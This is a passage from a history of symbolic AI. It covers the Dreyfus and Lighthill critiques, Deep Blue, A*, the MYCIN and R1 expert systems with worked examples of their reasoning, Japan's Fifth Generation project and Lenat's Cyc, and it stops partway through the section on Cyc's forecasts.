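Dreyfus (1965), in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, blamed the field's confidence on a belief that intelligent activities differ only in how complex they are. If that were true, success with easy puzzles would be a first step towards everything else. Dreyfus thought that people also rely on three abilities that step-by-step programs leave out:

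- *Fringe consciousness* is a vague awareness of things outside the focus of attention. A chess player may sense that one side of the board deserves a look before working out any moves.
- *Essence/accident discrimination* is the ability to tell what matters in a situation from what is incidental.
- *Ambiguity tolerance* is the ability to understand a remark from its context without first making every word precise.

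Dreyfus divided intelligent activity into four areas and judged that programs could handle the two that did not need these abilities. He thought the other two would need "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing example.

Seymour Papert, Minsky's collaborator, wrote a long rebuttal. In Daily Papert's version, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, he objects that Dreyfus could not imagine how a certain algorithm would work and so concluded that no algorithm would. This is a sound objection to the claim that digital computers could never do these things, since today's neural networks run on digital computers and cope well with ambiguous language. Muehlhauser defends Dreyfus by arguing that he often used "digital computer" to mean one programmed with the methods of the day. Read that way, Dreyfus's criticism was largely correct, and for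 roughly the right reasons. But he also claimed that the remaining areas needed a different kind of computer, which is hard to read as a claim about software alone, and he overestimated how much of the problem lay in the machine.

The mathematician James Lighthill, an expert on fluid flow, reached a similar verdict in a 1973 survey for Britain's Science Research Council, which paid for most British university science. He described the survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, as the view of "a lay person after two months" of reading and talking to researchers. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the Council commissioned it specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the country's most important AI laboratory. The *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973) contains the survey and replies from four other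 researchers, including Michie. John McCarthy, who co-wrote the Dartmouth proposal, complained in a separate reply, *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*, that Lighthill named many authors but no specific papers.

Lighthill approved of industrial automation and of using computers to study the brain. He criticized the work between the two, which aimed at general machine intelligence and used robots as its showpiece. He found the robots entirely disappointing and the chess programs no better than human amateurs. According to the encyclopedia article *Lighthill report*, he blamed the combinatorial explosion and said that programs needed detailed heuristics for each problem. He expected that within 25 years automation would become ordinary engineering, brain research would merge with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would abandon the work in between.

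The Council's motives don't show that Lighthill was wrong. His diagnosis matched what researchers were finding for themselves, and many were already turning to narrow programs full of specialist rules. His forecast was less accurate, because he assumed that the goal would disappear along with the method that had stalled. By 1998 much of the automation had become ordinary engineering, as he predicted. Researchers had also stopped making grand claims about general intelligence, as Avigad recalls in *Is Mathematics Obsolete?* (2025). But they had not abandoned robots or general intelligence, and the best-funded laboratories in the world now pursue both.

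### A plateau without a general winter

Many histories date the first AI winter from Lighthill's report, after which British government support shrank to a few universities. In the United States, Congress in 1973 barred ARPA from paying for research without a direct military purpose. A critical report on machine translation had already ended most American funding for that subject in 1966.

It is hard to see a winter across the whole field in Haigh's figures. Membership of the ACM's AI group doubled between 1969 and 1973, then nearly tripled in the five years after the report. By mid-1978 one in eleven ACM members belonged to the group, while the ACM as a whole had grown by less than 50% since 1969. Attendance at the main international conference reached nearly a thousand in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English books during the 1970s, after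 stalling in the mid-1960s, which many people remember as the golden age.

Any cuts fell hardest on the leading laboratories, which had received millions from ARPA with few conditions. Their members gave the lectures and wrote the memoirs, which would help explain why a local setback came to be accepted as the history of the whole field. But Nils Nilsson, who worked on Shakey, called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes".

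General problem solving therefore stopped advancing while AI as a whole kept growing. Researchers had other problems to work on, and sponsors were willing to fund the more practical ones.

### Chess, thirty years late

The deadline for Simon's chess prediction was November 1967. In 1970 Darrach wrote that MIT's chess program, which could then outplay some gifted amateurs, would probably "master the masters" in four or five years. No computer beat the reigning world champion in a match until May 1997, nearly thirty years after Simon's deadline, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov over six games. Deep Blue never held the official title, but Simon had allowed for rules that excluded computers.

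Deep Blue won with recognisably the method Simon had in mind. It searched through possible moves and replies, skipped lines that could not affect its choice and scored the resulting positions using chess knowledge that people had built in. It could examine about 200 million positions a second, 200 times the speed in the invented problem above. In that problem, the added speed would extend the search by just over two steps, so hardware alone would not have been enough. Deep Blue's designers also needed decades of work on which moves to skip and how to judge a position. Avigad calls the match a landmark success for symbolic AI and notes that AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, later eclipsed Deep Blue. AlphaZero still searched through moves, but it used a neural network to decide which were worth examining.

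Simon's other predictions for 1967 are harder to judge. Computers did eventually find important new theorems, though the most striking came decades later, from neural networks. Critics never agreed on a test for music. His prediction about psychology came closer to being right, because symbolic models of thought dominated the study of the mind for much of the late twentieth century, before neural models displaced many of them.

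### What people still use

The oldest surviving product of this research is a way of writing programs. Newell, Shaw and Simon invented programming languages to store chains of symbols whose length they could not know in advance. National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* credits these languages with introducing list processing, stacks and recursion, in which a procedure calls itself. According to This Could Be Important's *Allen Newell*, McCarthy's more elegant Lisp, from 1958, soon replaced them. People still program in Lisp, and most modern languages include some of its ideas.

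Shakey was a poor explorer but left two useful methods. One was STRIPS, a planning program from 1971. *Problem Solving* places it in a line that runs from GPS to the planners of the 1980s and 1990s. Each action has preconditions and effects, so that a robot can push a block only if it is next to it, and afterwards the block is somewhere else. The other was A*, a method of finding routes that Nilsson, Raphael and their colleague Peter Hart published in 1968. For each partial route, A* adds two numbers:

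estimated total = distance travelled so far + estimated distance remaining

The estimate can be the straight-line distance to the destination. A partial route that has covered 4 km and has 5 km left in a straight line has a total of 9 km. Another that has covered 3 km and has 8 km left has a total of 11 km, so the program extends the first. As long as the estimate is never too high, A* finds the shortest route. It avoids the explosion because many routes pass through the same junction, and the program needs to keep only the best way of reaching each junction. Games and robots still use A* and its descendants.

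Computer algebra systems, which rearrange formulas instead of calculating with numbers, grew partly out of programs that MIT students wrote in the 1960s to solve calculus problems. Engineers and scientists now use them routinely. Constraint solvers draw up timetables and check the designs of computer chips. To assign rooms to classes, for example, a solver picks a room for one class, crosses off the options this rules out, and goes back to change an earlier choice if some class has no room left. The worst cases can still take too long to solve, but many real timetables are much easier.

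All these tools work on problems that people have already stated precisely. That is much less than the general intelligence their inventors wanted, but the tools have lasted for decades.

Proof checkers have recently become the most prominent of them. A proof checker accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Finding a proof means searching through a rapidly growing number of possible steps, whereas checking one means going through it line by line. In 1957 Simon stressed that the Logic Theorist discovered proofs and did not merely verify them, a task for which he said "a simple algorithm could be devised". Checking has turned out to be symbolic AI's lasting contribution, and neural networks now do much of the discovering. Avigad describes an early system that combined the two, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which learned to write proofs for the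 checker Lean and solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

Two much larger projects followed in 2026. In September Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents wrote the proof in 11 days under one researcher. In October Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups. The classification catalogues the basic building blocks of symmetry, and its human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days. The work also exposed mostly minor errors in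 the published arguments.

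## Expert systems in companies and hospitals, 1972–1995

The builders of expert systems gave up on general problem solving and worked on one specialty at a time. They turned what specialists told them into rules of the form "if these conditions hold, then conclude this". A separate program, the inference engine, applied the rules to each new case, so in principle people could correct or add rules without rewriting the program.

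### Narrow promises and large ones

The builders of expert systems mostly made specific promises. The Stanford University team that began work on MYCIN in 1972 had found considerable evidence that doctors often chose antibiotics badly, and wanted a program to advise them. The team's retrospective, *Major Lessons from This Work*, describes the aim as a system that "could and would be used in hospitals and private practice".

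John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University (not the Drew McDermott who warned of an AI winter) wrote R1, a program to check and complete customers' orders for computers from the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). He recalls in *The Formative Years* (1981) that he guessed how long the work would take and the guess "somehow became a commitment". R1 had to configure at least 75% of orders correctly by the end of September 1979, and he delivered it a day and a half early.

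Both cases, and some of the press coverage, fit Muehlhauser's finding that the enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about useful narrow programs. In 1982 a *Fortune* article opened by ranking genuine machine intelligence alongside the Industrial Revolution, then spent most of its length on how hard it was to make even simple programs work. In 1984 the same writer called expert systems the biggest technology craze since genetic engineering, and reported that Marvin Minsky and Roger Schank, another senior researcher, thought the systems relied largely on 20-year-old techniques that cheaper computers had made practical.

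Others promised far more. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford computer scientist who did most to promote expert systems, wrote *The Fifth Generation* (1983) with Pamela McCorduck. They argued that national wealth would come to depend on knowledge and on machines that could process it, and that Japan's plan to build intelligent computers threatened American leadership. *Fortune* described hopes for a system that would combine the expertise of several medical specialists and outperform any doctor. Forecasters predicted a $4 billion market, but the actual market was about a tenth of that size, according to Gill's *Early Expert-Systems* (1995).

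None of these was a promise of human-level AI, so Muehlhauser is right about the kind of goal. But narrow programs can still be oversold. In *Expert Systems*, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) partly blamed the name "expert systems" for encouraging "unrealistic expectations about the state of the art".

### How MYCIN reached a conclusion

MYCIN had about 450 rules, plus some 1,000 facts in tables, and covered 120 organisms. One rule was roughly that if the organism is gram-positive (a result of a standard staining test), is round and grows in chains, there is suggestive evidence, with a strength of 0.7, that it is a streptococcus.

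The program used backward chaining, which means that it started from a question and worked back to the facts it needed:

1. It set itself the goal of identifying the organism and gathered every rule that concluded anything about identity.
2. It took one of these rules, such as the streptococcus rule, and checked the first condition, the staining result.
3. If other rules could establish that condition, it made the condition a new goal and worked on those rules. Otherwise it asked the doctor.
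4. If the condition held, it went on to the next one. If not, it dropped the rule and tried another.

The method produced focused questions, though not always sensible ones. The team had to add a rule that male patients are not pregnant, to stop the program from asking pointless questions before it had determined the patient's sex.

The 0.7 in the streptococcus rule is a certainty factor, a number that a medical expert attached to the rule. If the doctor was only 0.8 certain that the organism grew in chains, and fully certain of the rest, MYCIN multiplied the two numbers and recorded 0.56. When two rules supported the same conclusion, it combined their factors:

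combined factor = first + second × (1 − first)

With factors of 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The formula treats each factor as the share of the remaining doubt that its rule removes. The first rule removes 60% of the doubt, and the second removes half of the remaining 40%, which leaves 20%.

A single factor has roughly the same meaning when it is calculated from probabilities. If a doctor thinks there is a 20% chance of streptococcus and new evidence raises that chance to 60%, the doubt falls by half, from 80% to 40%, so the evidence has a factor of 0.5.

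The formula gives too high a total when pieces of evidence overlap. If the second rule relies on the same symptom as the first, it adds nothing and the total should stay at 0.6, but the formula still gives 0.8. Weak evidence also adds up too quickly. Ten rules with factors of only 0.3 would reach 0.97, so a patient with many vague symptoms could appear almost certain to have several different infections.

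The team knew about these problems and asked the people writing the rules to group overlapping evidence by hand. It later conceded that its attempt to justify the factors with probability theory was flawed. In practice, the numbers combined the strength of the evidence with the danger of leaving an infection untreated. A full probability calculation would have kept the two separate, but it needed more numbers than the experts were willing or able to give. Bayesian networks later made such calculations more manageable.

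MYCIN could do its job with rough certainty factors. In the first day or two of a severe infection, doctors rarely know the cause, so they treat for several likely organisms at once. The program therefore had to separate the plausible causes from the rest, but did not need to rank them exactly. The experts needed only four or five levels of certainty, and changing a factor from 0.7 to 0.8 made little difference.

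### MYCIN against the physicians

The team tested MYCIN three times. The last and best test, described in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), compared its prescriptions for meningitis with those of physicians. A doctor who did not know how MYCIN worked picked ten difficult cases from a county hospital's records. Five Stanford specialists in infectious disease, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that MYCIN used. They could consult any book and take as long as they liked. The comparison also included the treatment each patient had actually received.

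Eight specialists from other institutions then judged the ten prescriptions for every case. They did not know who had written each prescription, or that one prescriber was a computer. They counted a prescription as acceptable if it matched their own choice or was a reasonable alternative.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings, of 80 | Cases acceptable to a majority of the judges (five or more), of 10 | Cases where treatment missed a treatable cause |
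|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated Stanford specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Average of the five Stanford specialists | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated Stanford specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN beat the best specialist by only two ratings out of 80, though people often cite this result as a victory for the machine. The differences among the ten prescribers were statistically significant, but the ten included a student who did much worse than everyone else. With only ten cases, the study supports the claim that MYCIN did about as well as the specialists but gives little reason to think it did better.

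The result is still impressive for a program of 450 rules. Like MYCIN, the county hospital's doctors treated every treatable cause, but they were less selective and tended to prescribe several broad-spectrum drugs. In eight cases they gave two or three drugs, and in six of those, one drug or none would have been enough.

The low scores also show how much experts disagree. In one case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN and four of the judges prescribed penicillin. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory had identified the organism, and they marked MYCIN's choice unacceptable.

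### Why MYCIN never reached the wards

The team had intended to test MYCIN on hospital wards but never did, and in 1978 it retired the program's knowledge of infectious disease. The retrospective describes the plan as the "better mousetrap" theory that if researchers built a program that solved an important problem well, the world would take care of the rest. The team later called its expectations naive.

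MYCIN ran only on the kind of computer that research laboratories had. Moving it to smaller machines would have meant rewriting a large program in another language, which nobody on the team was keen to do. MYCIN covered only blood infections and meningitis, so a doctor would have needed it only occasionally. Using it also took up a doctor's time. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation*, from June 1978, begins with instructions for answering the questions and deleting typing mistakes. The doctor could not enter an important fact at the start and had to wait until the program prompted for it.

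The teaching-hospital doctors whom the team met every day either did not need or did not want help with antibiotics. The team seldom met the doctors elsewhere who might have needed it. Senator adds that diagnosis is a small part of a doctor's job, so even an excellent diagnostic program would save little time.

Funding was also a problem. Medical funding agencies wanted a finished product and assumed the team could extend the system to other infections by copying textbook sentences into rules. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the computer-science side of the work attracted funding.

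That side had more influence. The team removed the medical rules and offered the remaining program, EMYCIN, to other developers, who added their own rules for interpreting lung tests, advising on tax and diagnosing electronic faults. Wyatt, of University College London, credits EMYCIN with encouraging widespread experiments in universities and companies in the early 1980s and helping to create a thriving commercial sector.

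### R1 at Digital Equipment

R1, which DEC called XCON, became the sector's favourite success story. DEC let customers configure their own computers from about 420 supported components. A typical order contained around 90 of them, and hardly any two orders were the same. Some orders lacked an essential part or combined parts that would not work together. Technical editors checked each order by hand and drew up instructions for the factory, which slowed production. According to Bobrow and colleagues, DEC had tried and failed three times to automate the job with ordinary programs.

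R1 used forward chaining, which starts from the known facts. On every cycle, the program finds the rules whose conditions currently hold, applies one of them and updates the facts. This often makes new rules applicable. McDermott's technical report *R1* (1980) gives the rules for power supplies, which work as follows. Suppose R1 has just placed a unibus adaptor, a part that connects other devices to the computer, and the order has no unused power supply or regulator:

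| Cycle | What R1 finds | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The adaptor has room for a power supply, but none is available | Adds a power supply to the order |
| 2 | A power supply is available, but this adaptor also needs a regulator | Adds a regulator to the order |
| 3 | Both parts are available | Puts both in the cabinet |

In cycles 2 and 3, a more general rule that would install the power supply by itself also applies. When two rules apply, R1 uses the more specific one. McDermott could therefore handle an exception by adding a rule for it, without changing the general rule.

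The technical report also reproduces an order for 142 components. R1 worked through about 1,250 cycles before it began printing its diagrams. It added five missing parts, including a regulator of the kind in the table. The order also included ten disk drives of one type but only one controller, which could support eight. R1 connected eight drives, left out the other two and noted that the customer might have forgotten a second controller.

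In this example, R1 never had to undo a decision, because each step gave it enough information to choose an acceptable next one. It therefore avoided the combinatorial explosion that defeated general problem solvers. It searched only when fitting certain circuit boards into a limited space, and even then it rarely tried more than a few arrangements.

### Getting the rules and keeping them right

McDermott had a prototype within about three months. The experts could easily describe the main stages of their job, but they had great difficulty listing the exceptions. He repeatedly asked whether they had left anything out, and they assured him they had not. Then they saw R1's output, looked at him "strangely", and asked how the program could have done such a thing. The missing knowledge usually seemed obvious once someone had explained it.

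John McDermott, who built R1 to configure computer orders for Digital Equipment Corporation, found that experts could recognise a mistake much more easily than they could state the rule that would prevent it. So he ran orders through R1, showed experts the results and wrote new rules to fix whatever they objected to. The rules had to cover many special cases. In a sample of 20 orders, R1 used about a third of its rules on every order and never used another third.

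| Date | Rules | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | Prototype handles simple orders |
| September 1979 | 750 | Experts have spent months correcting it |
| June 1980 | 500 | McDermott's group has rewritten and simplified it |
| December 1980 | 850 | It has new abilities and many corrections |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | It configures all VAX-11 computers made in the United States |
| 1986 | 3,500 | It also configures the more complicated PDP-11 family |

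In autumn 1979, six experts examined R1's work on 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, nearly all in details that human configurers did not work out. DEC put the program into regular use in January 1980. By April, experts had checked more than 300 further orders and found only nine configurations unacceptable.

R1 did much worse as more of DEC's factories adopted it. Between May and December 1980, staff filed problem reports on about 40% of orders, although people at DEC had expected R1 to get at least 90% right. About two-fifths of the reports came from misunderstandings by the person reporting or errors in the data that staff had entered, so perhaps a quarter of all orders revealed a real fault in R1's rules or its descriptions of parts. McDermott attributed the problems to R1 having processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders. By 1986 it was configuring over 97% of orders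 for VAX-11 computers, though some of those configurations may have contained errors.

Some complaints arose because R1 did what DEC had requested, which was to add parts missing from an order. But factory staff who received an incomplete order built what they could and asked the customer about the rest. About a fifth of orders were incomplete, and R1's diagrams for them were useless on the factory floor until McDermott and two DEC employees changed the program.

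DEC formed a group of 12 people to maintain R1. The group needed about a year, and much help from Carnegie Mellon, before it could do the work by itself. Stephen Polit of DEC wrote in *R1 And Beyond* that maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system, because a system that nobody updates soon becomes obsolete. DEC started training its own maintainers, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

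Only about a third of the roughly 2,500 rules that DEC added to the original program covered new types of computer. About half refined what R1 already did, and the rest extended it to tasks such as laying out cables. By 1986 the company had spent more than 50 person-years on the program and had nearly cancelled it three times. McDermott worried that managers still expected R1 to be free of errors one day, as a finished program should be. He compared it instead to a human expert, who is never finished while alive.

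R1 was still worth the trouble. Customers paid only when their machines worked, so each wrong or missing part delayed DEC's income. Published estimates of the savings range from $25 million to $40 million a year. The $40 million figure is an estimate for 1986 from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook, which Muehlhauser quotes. The $25 million figure is also widely repeated, but it is harder to trace to anyone who calculated it. If a person-year cost $100,000, the 50 person-years would have cost $5 million, and even savings of $25 million a year would have repaid that in under three months.

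### What became of the early systems

DEC's experience was better than most. Gill followed up by telephone on many of the commercial expert systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992, most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving.

Gill found that many systems were short-lived because users had not accepted them, their developers had left, the company had struggled to move from building them to maintaining them, or priorities had changed. These problems were more common than technical or economic failure, which is good evidence against the idea that expert systems simply didn't work. But such a survey depends partly on what people remember and are willing to admit, and some may have found it easier to blame a reorganisation than a bad program.

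Management problems are also hard to separate from technical ones. Losing developers harms any software, but it harmed expert systems more, because they stored knowledge as rules that needed constant correction and that few people knew how to write. DEC could afford a permanent staff and a training programme for software that affected almost every computer it sold, but a company with a small system for one department probably could not.

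Companies continued to build expert systems for a while. By 1988 DEC had 40 in use. The chemical company DuPont had 100 in use and another 500 in development, and estimated that they saved it $10 million a year. If those savings came from the 100 systems in use, each saved an average of about $100,000 a year, which was useful but too little to make expert systems a new source of national wealth.

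### The bust, and the rules that stayed

When Drew McDermott opened the 1984 panel that gave the AI winter its name, he described "deep unease" among colleagues who had worked in AI for more than about four years. They feared that expectations were too high and would end in disaster. He urged researchers to discipline themselves and educate the public.

Inflated expectations were only one cause of the bust. Firms such as Teknowledge, Inference Corporation, Carnegie Group and IntelliCorp (all four now defunct) sold consulting and "shells", which were inference engines without rules, much like EMYCIN. Senator explains that shells were a poor business because the main expense was gathering the knowledge, and a customer who bought a shell still had to pay for that. Buyers wanted systems that already contained the knowledge of their own industry.

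The makers of Lisp machines had a different problem, competition from general-purpose workstations. Researchers wrote most AI programs in Lisp, and companies such as Symbolics and Lisp Machine Incorporated sold workstations designed to run it. In 1986 Bobrow and colleagues still considered these machines a promising way to deliver expert systems to users. But Sun and Apollo were selling general-purpose machines to a much larger market, which paid for faster improvement, and developers could rewrite their AI programs in ordinary languages. DEC had already rewritten the software that ran R1's rules. In 1981 the Lisp version took about 15 minutes of computing time for an average order on a DEC VAX computer, and tests suggested that a version in another language would take a minute and a half.

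Rule-based programming outlasted the expert-systems industry. Oracle and other database companies built rule processing into their products, and NASA developed a free rule language called CLIPS, partly inspired by Inference Corporation's software. Many companies now use business-rule engines, which apply the same kind of if-then rules to everyday decisions. An insurer might have a rule that if a driver is under 21 and the car is a sports model, an employee must review the application. If the insurer changes the age limit, someone can edit that rule without changing the rest of the software. Several of these engines are based on the Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy developed at Carnegie Mellon for the family of languages in which McDermott wrote R1. The algorithm stores which conditions already hold, so the program doesn't have to recheck every rule on each cycle.

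These engines avoid much of the difficulty McDermott had with his experts. An insurer's rules come from its contracts, its policies and the law, so somebody has already put them into words.

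## The Fifth Generation project and Cyc

The expert systems of the early 1980s ran on slow or expensive machines and had no knowledge outside their specialties. Japan's government tried to fix the first problem by paying for computers that would perform logical inference very quickly. In the United States, Douglas Lenat tried to fix the second by having people write down everyday knowledge, one statement at a time, for four decades. The two projects tested whether symbolic AI had fallen short only because it lacked resources.

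### What Japan set out to build

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) started planning the Fifth Generation project in 1979, and its committees held well over a hundred meetings. According to *Introduction to the fifth generation*, MITI announced the project at a conference in October 1981, alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. The name came from counting generations of computer hardware, starting with vacuum tubes and reaching dense chips in the fourth generation. The fifth was meant to depart from the usual design, in which a processor carries out one instruction after another.

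*Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) reproduces the official account of the plan. Its broad objective was "knowledge information processing", which meant drawing conclusions from large stores of facts and rules. The plan also set a measurable goal of building, within ten years, a prototype with 1,000 processors that performed between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second.

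In 1982 MITI and private companies founded the Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) to carry out the project. MITI later extended the project to eleven years and spent about 54 billion yen. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) converts this to about $417 million and puts the staff at around 100 young engineers.

The public heard bigger promises. Creative Computing (1984) told readers that difficult programming languages and the problem of "putting human knowledge into machine form" would disappear. In the same issue, the project's director, Kazuhiro Fuchi, said the project's purpose was to develop basic technology and that anyone who wanted short-term benefits did not need a national project. Wolfgang Bibel (1992), in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, later complained that the public had mistaken a vision in the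 first report for the project's final targets. But he also wrote that the vision was there "for political reasons", so the organisers share the blame for the misunderstanding.

### How the machines reasoned

ICOT built everything around logic programming. An ordinary program lists the steps a computer should take. A logic program lists facts and rules, and the computer works out which of them answer a question. Suppose a program contains two facts and a rule:

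- Aiko is a parent of Ken.
- Ken is a parent of Yumi.
- A person is a grandparent of a child if the person is a parent of someone who is a parent of the child.

To find Yumi's grandparent, the computer applies the rule, finds that Ken is Yumi's parent, and then finds that Aiko is Ken's parent. That takes three logical inferences, so a machine that makes 100 million inferences per second could answer about 33 million such questions per second.

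The project began with Prolog, a language that tries one rule at a time and goes back to try another if the first one fails. That process is hard to divide among hundreds of processors, so ICOT developed its own language, KL1. Each KL1 rule begins with a test. Processors can run the tests for several rules at the same time, but once a rule passes, the program commits to it and drops the others, so the processors don't have to keep track of abandoned alternatives. However, KL1 does not search through all the possibilities by itself, so the programmer has to write that search. Bibel admitted that KL1 was no longer a pure logic language but considered it the best compromise available.

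### What the machines did by 1992

ICOT demonstrated its machines in June 1992. According to Bibel, they reached 100 million inferences per second, the bottom of the target range. The project's projections implied that a single large machine would reach the top of the range, a billion, in about 2000. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* counts about 1,000 processors "in total", across several machines. Programs ran dozens to hundreds of times faster than on a single processor. Even the operating system, at about 133,000 lines, was written in KL1.

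So the engineers met their main numerical goals, or came close, but the applications were less convincing. ICOT built programs to do legal reasoning, prove theorems, analyse genetic data and write other programs, and described some of them as good enough for practical use. Bibel judged the project an outstanding scientific success but put its economic impact at "close to zero".

Ehud Shapiro (1992), whose programming language had influenced KL1, was harsher. Shapiro likened the evaluation workshop to psychological warfare, in which members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to urge two MITI officials to keep ICOT alive. Shapiro also wanted ICOT to continue, but wrote that its applications had shown that the approach was practical, not that it was better than the alternatives. Commercial products were not well on their way by then, as supporters had hoped. Both evaluators'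 admissions deserve more weight than their praise, because both had believed in logic programming from the start.

Shapiro thought the applications were weak because ICOT's researchers had chosen problems to show off the machines, whereas people with a real need might have found better uses for them. A deeper problem was visible by 1986, when ICOT helped to open a centre for promoting AI because many Japanese companies had tried expert systems but nobody had established good methods for developing them. So the project's organisers knew six years before the final demonstration that the spread of expert systems depended on something other than speed. Faster inference does not supply missing rules and does little against the combinatorial explosion.

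### Why ordinary processors caught up

ICOT's large programs ran only on ICOT's machines. A version of KL1 for ordinary Unix computers was good enough for learning the language but too slow and limited to run the major software, so most outside researchers could not try the results. MITI paid for two more years of work, from 1993, to move the software to standard computers.

By then the special hardware was losing its advantage. A special design might be five times as fast as an ordinary processor when its engineers start work, but take four years to build. If ordinary processors quadruple in speed every three years, the rate ICOT recorded for its own processors, they will become more than six times as fast in those four years and overtake the special design. As in the contest with Lisp machines, sales in a much larger market also paid for new designs of ordinary processors, while ICOT built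 only a handful of machines for its own researchers.

Bibel described this race in 1992 and thought machines designed for logic would eventually win, but they have not. Most speakers at the workshop already thought the software would matter more than the hardware in the long run, and some called the spending on hardware a mistake.

### What its defenders count in its favour

Fuchi had promised basic technology, and by that standard the project did fairly well. It trained a generation of Japanese researchers and brought them into an international field that, according to Bibel, had rarely taken them seriously. ICOT also gave its software away and correctly predicted that parallel computers would become common, although almost none of them run logic programs.

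Bibel's best argument is that other countries responded to the Japanese project by founding research institutes, several of which he considers its direct consequences. One of them, the European Computer-Industry Research Centre in Munich, developed an early language for solving problems with many constraints, and companies still use its descendants to plan production and staff rotas. This use has lasted, but it is an indirect result of the project and far from the intelligent computers that the public expected.

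The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, on which DARPA spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993. It had three military goals: a self-driving vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for Air Force pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. The vehicle followed roads in tests but never became the scout that the Army wanted. DARPA's clearest success was a more modest program from related research on planning, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART), which US forces used to schedule transport during the Gulf crisis of 1990–91. Russell and Norvig report in their textbook that DART took hours to produce plans that had taken weeks, and that DARPA thought it had repaid 30 years of spending on AI. DARPA was judging its own program, but DART clearly met a need.

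### Lenat's argument for Cyc

American companies responded to Japan by forming a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which took on Lenat's Cyc project in 1984. Lenat was well known for Eurisko, a program that invented its own rules of thumb. In 1981 it helped him win a national tournament in which players designed fleets of spaceships. But Lenat had to inspect its work every morning and delete bad rules, and he credited himself with 60% of the victory. Left alone, the program eventually stopped producing useful ideas. Lenat concluded that it lacked the common sense that people draw on when they get stuck.

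*CYC* (Lenat, 1995) explains why Lenat thought a computer could not at first acquire common sense by reading, although that would be much easier. In "The box is in the pen", the pen must be an enclosure, and in "The pen is in the box", it is probably for writing. A reader who knows the usual sizes of boxes and pens sees this at once. Lenat believed that a computer without such knowledge could not work it out, and that statistics about which words appear together would not help. He argued that learning in general had the same problem, because people learn only at the edge of what they already know.

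Lenat's solution was to "prime the pump" by having people write about a million statements of common sense by hand. That was meant to be enough for Cyc to start learning more by reading, beginning in the mid-1990s. Lenat wrote that he had known there was little chance of success but had seen no alternative.

### One assertion and one inference

Cyc's assertions are things too obvious for an encyclopedia to mention. One of Lenat's examples is that you have to be awake to eat. In a logical form that a computer can use, it becomes:

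for every person *p* and time *t*, if *p* is eating at *t*, then *p* is awake at *t*

Suppose a hospital's kitchen records that Mary ate lunch at noon, while its surgical records show her under general anaesthetic from 11 to 1. Cyc could reason as follows:

1. Mary was eating at noon, so she was awake at noon.
2. Noon falls between 11 and 1, so Mary was under general anaesthetic at noon.
3. People under general anaesthetic are not awake, so Mary was not awake at noon.
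4. The first and third conclusions contradict each other, so at least one of the records is probably wrong.

Lenat's group had a prototype that checked databases in this way. It could detect, for example, a record that showed someone being hired before they were born.

Most common sense has exceptions. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery. Cyc therefore treats most assertions as true by default and places each one in a context, such as daily life or an operating theatre. Lenat's group first assigned every assertion a numerical certainty, much as MYCIN's builders had, but stopped because dozens of people were inventing numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules. Cyc instead collects the arguments for and against a conclusion and compares them.

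### The forecasts and the count

Lenat kept forecasting that Cyc would soon be able to learn by itself:

| Date | Size of Cyc | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Just begun | Staff will encode 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 1993 |
| About 1990 | 1 million assertions | Cyc will learn mainly by reading from about 1995 |
| 1995 | 1 million, rewritten in a new language | Hopes for reading and learning in the next ten years are "very high" |
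| 2001 | 1.5 million | Cyc will know as much as a typical person by 2007, and all that humanity knows by 2011 |

Cyc did not grow between 1990 and 1995 because the staff had to re-enter much of its knowledge. Its first language could not easily express statements such as "Austin is between Dallas and San Antonio".

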